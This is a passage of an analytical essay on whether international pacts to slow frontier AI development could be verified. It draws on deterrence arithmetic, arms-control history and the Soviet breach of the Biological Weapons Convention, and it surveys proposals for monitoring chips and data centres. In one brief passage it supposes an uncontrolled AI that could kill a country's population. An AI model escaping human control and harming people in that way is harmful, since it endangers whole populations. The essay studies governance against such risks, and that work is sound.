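A year after the Red Lines call, the leading American AI companies and two governments made a series of promises in less than three weeks.

| Pledge | What it promises | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 September | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Yes |
| OpenAI, in response | The same | Yes |
| United States and China, 25 September | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | No announced limit to check |
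| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at six companies | Yes, but voluntary |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

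Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing in these pledges to arms inspectors, though a company that invites them voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave. How useful they are will depend on who chooses them, what they may look at and whom they may tell. Biopreparat admitted British and American visitors in 1991 but kept the plague laboratories closed to them.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". As the Associated Press and Forbes described it, the accord covers how companies govern themselves and does not cap what they build. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed all its procedures even if the company was developing AI as fast as it could.

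Neither arrangement lets one country check another. An American auditor's report might reassure American customers, but it would give Beijing little reason to believe the United States was holding back. Even the Soviet officials who toured Fort Detrick in 1972 and saw the buildings for themselves were unimpressed. Chinese companies did not sign the accord, so it gives Washington no information about them either.

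The agreement between Washington and Beijing is the only one of the four that involves rival states. Axios reported that it provides for an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and that the next exchange is due by November. In 2023, Shoker and colleagues had recommended crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and argued that such measures can start small and grow into formal rules. The BWC is a discouraging precedent, because its parties have had to send each other annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks since 1987, and these have not led to inspections. An incident channel could still be valuable in an emergency, but only if the government using it tells the truth. When Washington asked about Sverdlovsk in 1980, Moscow falsely blamed tainted meat.

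The United States and China already have one understanding that limits their use of AI. As the Red Lines organisers point out, both have agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The understanding has no inspectors, but it may be fairly safe from violation, because it is hard to see why either leader would want to hand that control to a machine. When the United States joined the BWC, it too was promising to do without something it had already decided it did not want.

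Slowing the development of AI is different, because the companies want what they would be giving up. In the FAQ, the organisers still mention Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of red lines in practice. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That position is close to the inevitability argument, applied by a company to itself. Unlike the Soviet Union, Anthropic changed its promise in public, so its rivals and critics knew about the change.

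## When a pact without inspections holds, and how AI compares

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States suffered no known harm as a result. Whether a partner will cheat is a separate question from whether its cheating matters, and simple arithmetic helps distinguish the two. It also shows why an agreement that suited the United States in 1972 might be a bad one for governments negotiating over AI.

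### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if others catch it in time, which means before it has secured the gain. If p is the chance that they catch it in time, cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L).

For the state that complies, the pact is worth keeping as long as B is greater than qH, where B is the state's benefit from the pact, q is the chance that its partner cheats, and H is the harm that this cheating does.

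The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. Only the gain and the harm differ between the columns.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (G) | 5 | 180 |
| Loss if caught in time (L) | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating pays if p is below | 20% | 90% |
| Benefit of the pact to the honest party (B) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from the partner's cheating (H) | 5 | 200 |
| Pact is worth keeping if q is below | Worth keeping at any q | 5% |

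When the stakes are low, a 30 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a state from cheating, because it expects to gain 3.5 and lose 6. When they are high, even an 80 per cent chance is not enough, because the state expects to gain 36 and lose 16. For a 50 per cent chance to be enough, the other parties would have to raise the penalty from 20 to 180, the size of the prize. If they impose no penalty, a state still gains by cheating unless it is certain to be caught in time. Iklé raised this objection to responses that merely restore the military balance.

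The stakes change the honest party's best choice even more. When they are low, it should keep the pact even if it knows its partner is cheating, but when they are high, it should leave if it thinks the chance of cheating is more than one in twenty.

Verification helps the honest party by discouraging cheating and by limiting the damage from it. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping a violation before it does harm. H in the high-stakes column then falls from 200 to 20, and the honest party can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that its partner will try to cheat.

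H should include only the extra harm that arises because the honest party held back its own work or failed to prepare. A rival that would have built the weapon openly without a pact does much of the same harm either way, so counting all the harm it does would overestimate H.

The model also treats a state as having one set of interests. In Moscow, Ovchinnikov could win money and influence from a secret programme while the Soviet state bore the risk of exposure. A violation can therefore be worthwhile for the people who propose it even when the risks to their country outweigh the benefits.

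### Why states refuse the inspections they need

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a fuller model, in which one state may try to arm in secret, period after period, while a rival watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The rival detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. If the two sides avoid an arms race or a war they save a total of S, and the rival can use that saving to reward compliance. D is how much better off the first state would be if it succeeded in arming than if the rival caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount that they apply to future gains, a pact without inspections can hold only if

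[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λD − *k*.

The right-hand side is what the state expects to gain from one secret attempt to arm. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the state succeeds and everyone can see it, or because the rival finds out first.

The speed of development matters a great deal. Let S be 20, D be 100 and *k* be 2, again in invented units. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the rival needs about a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If success is 20 per cent likely, the rival needs a detection chance of nearly 88 per cent. A technology that a state can develop quickly may therefore be unsuitable for an uninspected pact, even if the prize is no larger.

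The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 are the best examples of pacts that held without inspections. They limited large warships and held down naval competition until the mid-1930s. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none, because a factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers.

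Inspections would have helped with aircraft and armies, but Britain refused them. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

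Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors in the same way. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons was also responsible for his personal safety, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He therefore had reason to keep inspectors out even after he had given up the weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors could have established whether Iraq still had them, and note that American investigators did so after the invasion. But those investigators were working in an occupied country, which makes their success less reassuring.

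Without the trade-off, their model always allows a deal, no matter how tempting the weapon is. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating at once, leaving the honest side no worse off than if it had never signed. So large values of G and H are a much more serious objection to an uninspected pact than to an inspected one. The practical task is to design inspections that reveal compliance and little else. The negotiators of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles did this by giving up "anytime anywhere" inspections. They placed a sensor at a missile factory to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

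### The bargain of 1972

Biological weapons were dual use and Western intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor, so Coe and Vaynman's model would not predict an uninspected deal between the superpowers. Washington and Moscow did sign a treaty, but Coe and Vaynman count something as a deal only if neither side arms, so the treaty does not qualify. The model also allows for a state that tolerates its rival's secret arming because responding is not worth it, which is roughly what the United States had decided to do.

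In the simpler model, H was small for the United States, which had nuclear weapons and had already concluded that it had no use for biological weapons. B came mainly from keeping a cheap weapon away from poorer states. The United States could therefore accept a very high q, perhaps even the certainty that Moscow would cheat. H was larger for its European allies, which were within range of Soviet bombers.

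For the Soviets, G was modest in hindsight, though the programme's supporters expected more from genetic engineering. Outsiders needed 14½ years to get proof, and the Soviet Union could veto any complaint, so p and L were both low enough for even a modest gain to make cheating attractive. The low stakes made the violation tolerable to Washington without making it unlikely.

An AI pact could rely on the same reasoning only if a secret lead in AI did little harm.

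### What a secret lead in AI might be worth

Nobody knows how large G and H are for AI. An undated OpenAI paper on international security describes substantial uncertainty about AI progress and its geopolitical effects, and compares the present to the first years of the Cold War.

If AI is like most industrial technologies, a secret lead would bring some profits and some better weapons, and rivals would soon catch up. A government might reasonably decide that this was not worth a scandal. But if a lead lets its owner automate research and pull further ahead, or disable an opponent's nuclear forces, the gain could exceed any penalty. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would limit the harm to either of them as long as their deterrents survived, but many other countries would not have that protection.

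| | Biological weapons in 1972 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small for a nuclear power, in hindsight | Unknown, possibly decisive |
| Harm to the honest party | Small for the United States, larger for its allies | Unknown, and larger if AI can weaken nuclear deterrence |
| Time available for detection | Many years, as it turned out | Possibly months |
| Likely response | Private protest | Loss of reputation, possibly sanctions or a renewed race |

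The penalty, L, may also shrink as the prize, G, grows. In the agreement Finke imagines, governments comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter especially if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it. A government that expected AI to make it self-sufficient or dominant would have less reason to care what its trading partners thought.

Fear of the technology, by contrast, gives governments a reason to keep a pact on AI. Anthrax in a Soviet warehouse mostly endangered people in other countries and those who lived nearby. A government that believed an uncontrolled AI could kill its own population would see much less to gain from building one in secret. Finke assumes that the parties would take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. If only one party did, it would have the most to lose if the other cheated.

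### What a large training run leaves to observe

Training one of the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. It also cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could examine that many sites, but they could never examine every laboratory that owns a fermenter.

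According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment is the most recognisable feature. Smaller sites may escape notice.

AI chips can be traced because they depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for the best AI chips is currently infeasible. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would only have to search for chips made before the pact began.

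That search would still be large. The research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so governments could presumably find more. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a small fraction of these would fill many data centres.

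People can also provide evidence, as Pasechnik did. A large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using information from companies that sell the specialised equipment data centres need besides chips. It also proposes combining satellite pictures and news reports with inspections of suspicious sites. A picture could then lead to a visit, which was not possible with the satellite pictures of Sverdlovsk.

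But a satellite cannot show what the chips are computing. A data centre used to train a forbidden system may look the same from the outside as one used to serve customers, just as the main buildings at Stepnogorsk showed no outward sign of the fermenters inside. Checking the work inside requires access to the site or trustworthy monitoring equipment.

### What weakens the signs

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A pact that limits large training runs therefore covers less each year unless its members lower the limit, and a lower limit is harder to enforce.

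Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 100 megawatts today, and that better methods halve the computing it requires every year. Its power needs would fall below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect during the fourth year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so if the secret project could also obtain the newest chips, the run would fall below that threshold in just under two years. The annual halving is an invented figure, but the comparison shows why the chip factories matter, because satellites could reliably detect the run for more than a year longer if the project couldn't get new chips.

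Developers may also learn to spread a training run over several smaller sites, each of which would use less power, employ fewer people and look more like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing needed falls. Monitoring declared chips would get more expensive but remain possible, because inspectors could still check each one. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, so it may be too hopeful if those become good enough for dangerous work.

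Some writers therefore want to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, in four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations that do high-risk work, checking how declared chips are used, and preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge. It includes loss of privacy among the drawbacks. Ideas are much harder to track than chips, and inspectors would have to judge what a researcher was trying to achieve, as they would have under the research ban in the 1969 British draft.

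### Proposals for checking an AI pact

The most ambitious proposals would bring nearly all advanced chips under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone AI systems far more capable than people, possibly for decades, until developers could build them safely. Governments would move chips into monitored facilities and introduce the restrictions in stages. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off.

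Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one. Seven would put inspectors on site and six would use satellites. Two contain no measures for finding hidden chips. Overall, the proposals focus more on supervising known data centres than on the harder problem of finding secret ones. The same imbalance in a biological treaty would have helped Biopreparat hide its most incriminating work, which was at sites that Moscow would not have declared.

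The main technical problem at declared sites is to check the work without stealing its results. A data centre may hold commercial secrets, military projects and the trained AI systems themselves, and knowing its location and layout could help an enemy sabotage it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes equipment used only for verification and a data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse sensitive information without disclosing it. The approach resembles the sensor at the missile factory. The report judges that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons.

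Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verification. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, which might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They also say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Epoch AI's much lower figure of 15 per cent is compatible with this, because a government can declare a data centre that outsiders have not found. The 99 per cent estimate is therefore most useful if governments are honest.

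Every proposal combines several methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends this so that one method can cover the weaknesses of another. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5 per cent. Real methods are not fully independent, however. Soviet secrecy, for example, hampered satellite analysts, readers of scientific journals and potential informants all at once. According to the same survey, nobody has yet established how well some of the chip-based methods would work in practice.

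Baker, who reviewed nuclear verification to draw lessons for AI, is optimistic, provided that governments prepare. He finds no known major failure by the strongest systems for verifying agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, so he thinks governments could accept disclosing the locations of data centres. Because each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one, he recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and expanding it later. The BWC is a counterexample, since its members have failed for half a century to add inspectors to it.

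Governments may also choose to restrict only what they can check. According to War on the Rocks, negotiators who had sought a complete ban on nuclear tests settled in 1963 for a treaty that left out underground tests, where a ban would have required intrusive inspections. A similar AI treaty might cover only the largest training runs. It would be easier to trust, but developers would have a strong incentive to put their effort into smaller runs and better algorithms, as the naval powers kept building other arms when they could not build battleships.

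A stricter limit can also require closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that a country with nuclear expertise needs closer monitoring under a complete ban than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. Plan A would let supervised AI projects continue, and Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. Under a treaty that halted progress for decades, a secret project would only need to surpass AI capabilities that were no longer advancing. A complete halt may be safer if everyone complies, but it would require better detection.

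The chance of cheating can also change during such a long agreement, for instance when a new government takes power. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that political uncertainty at home can make arms control possible. A government that trusts its rival's current leader may still want inspectors in place to check on the next one.

### How soon detection has to come

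Even 14½ years of secrecy brought the Soviet Union little advantage, but outsiders may have much less time with AI. Besides the seven-month American lead over China, Finke gives a year as the fastest planned construction time for the very largest data centres. Together these figures suggest that inspectors should plan on a timescale of months, though neither is an estimate of how long a secret project would need.

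The table gives the chance of catching a secret project before it succeeds, if outsiders have the same chance of finding it every year.

| Annual chance of detection | Project needs 7 months | Project needs 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% | 97% |
| 90% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

In the earlier high-stakes example, outsiders needed a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. Even very good detection falls short of this if the secret project takes only seven months, but moderately good detection is enough if the project takes five years. Anything that slows the project, such as a shortage of chips, is therefore as valuable as another way of finding it.

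The AI Futures Project relies on both effects. In its scenario, it gives a secret project a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The estimate is of the chance of winning, so it is not directly comparable with the 14½ years that the Soviet programme stayed hidden. It also assumes an elaborate verification system that does not yet exist, so it would presumably be higher under a pact without inspections.

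A reader of the group's blog objected that China might gain from such a pact even if its secret project failed, because the pact would slow the United States down. That gives China a reason to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, since it could benefit from the American slowdown while complying, without risking exposure. The objection is stronger if Chinese leaders expect little punishment, because a secret project would then carry little risk.

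### What would happen after detection

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control, argues that the United States is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement and negotiations. It also says the United States often keeps observing a treaty long after its opponent has stopped. The private protests of 1990 fit that description. If rivals expect the same reluctance in an AI pact, L will be small even if detection is excellent. The problem may be worse for a more valuable pact, since its members would be more reluctant to endanger it by punishing a violator.

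That is not always a mistake. According to another article in War on the Rocks, people often misunderstand the effects of treaty violations. By the arithmetic above, an honest party should tolerate a violation if the pact still does it more good than harm, as the United States did with the BWC. But it needs to make that choice knowingly and avoid telling its rival in advance.

The simplest response to cheating on an AI pact would be to resume development. Whether the honest party could do so in time would depend on what it had kept. If it had dismantled its data centres, rebuilding them would take many months. If its chips were still in monitored buildings, it could restart much sooner, and the cheat would gain less. A dishonest party could restart just as quickly, however, so this AI equivalent of mobilisation capacity would help both parties unless inspectors could detect a restart at once.

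### Is AI easier to monitor than biology?

The argument that an AI agreement would be easier to police than a ban on biological weapons rests on the physical equipment. AI chips come from a few factories, use a lot of power and are mostly in large buildings. Inspectors who suspect a violation in a supervised data centre can have the electricity cut off. The essential part of a biological weapons programme can be a sealed tube of bacteria, which a scientist can carry out of a laboratory in his pocket and use to grow a new stock.

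Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, expect AI to be about as hard to control as biology. They examined how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but it has few uses outside weapons and power stations, so governments can admit inspectors without revealing much else. Modern biotechnology is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. The same is true of drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and recent space technology. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The BWC is almost the only agreement they find there, and they regard its verification problems as support for their theory.

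Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will join this group and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, which governments will not want to show because they will use similar code everywhere. This is a strong argument against limiting particular military uses of AI. It is a weaker argument against limiting large training runs, which inspectors could measure partly from chips and electricity. Vaynman and Volpe's study left out components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test controls on chips, though they say most of the omitted technologies would also have counted as hard to distinguish and widely used. Wasil and colleagues give some reason for hope, since they argue that governments will probably accept more openness if they think the danger is greater.

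Both views can be right about different activities. Large training runs, like the bombproof factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk, are easier to find than most biological work. Small training runs and new algorithms are harder to find, like the few rooms that a modest biological programme would need. An AI treaty is difficult because dangerous work may move from large training runs to these less visible activities within a few years.

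For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting use instead of possession, as the Geneva Protocol did. Outsiders can usually see an attack more easily than a laboratory, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this lets outsiders respond only after the damage. Such a rule could still help with AI-guided weapons or cyber attacks, where one violation might be survivable. It would be much less useful against an AI system that was dangerous once trained.
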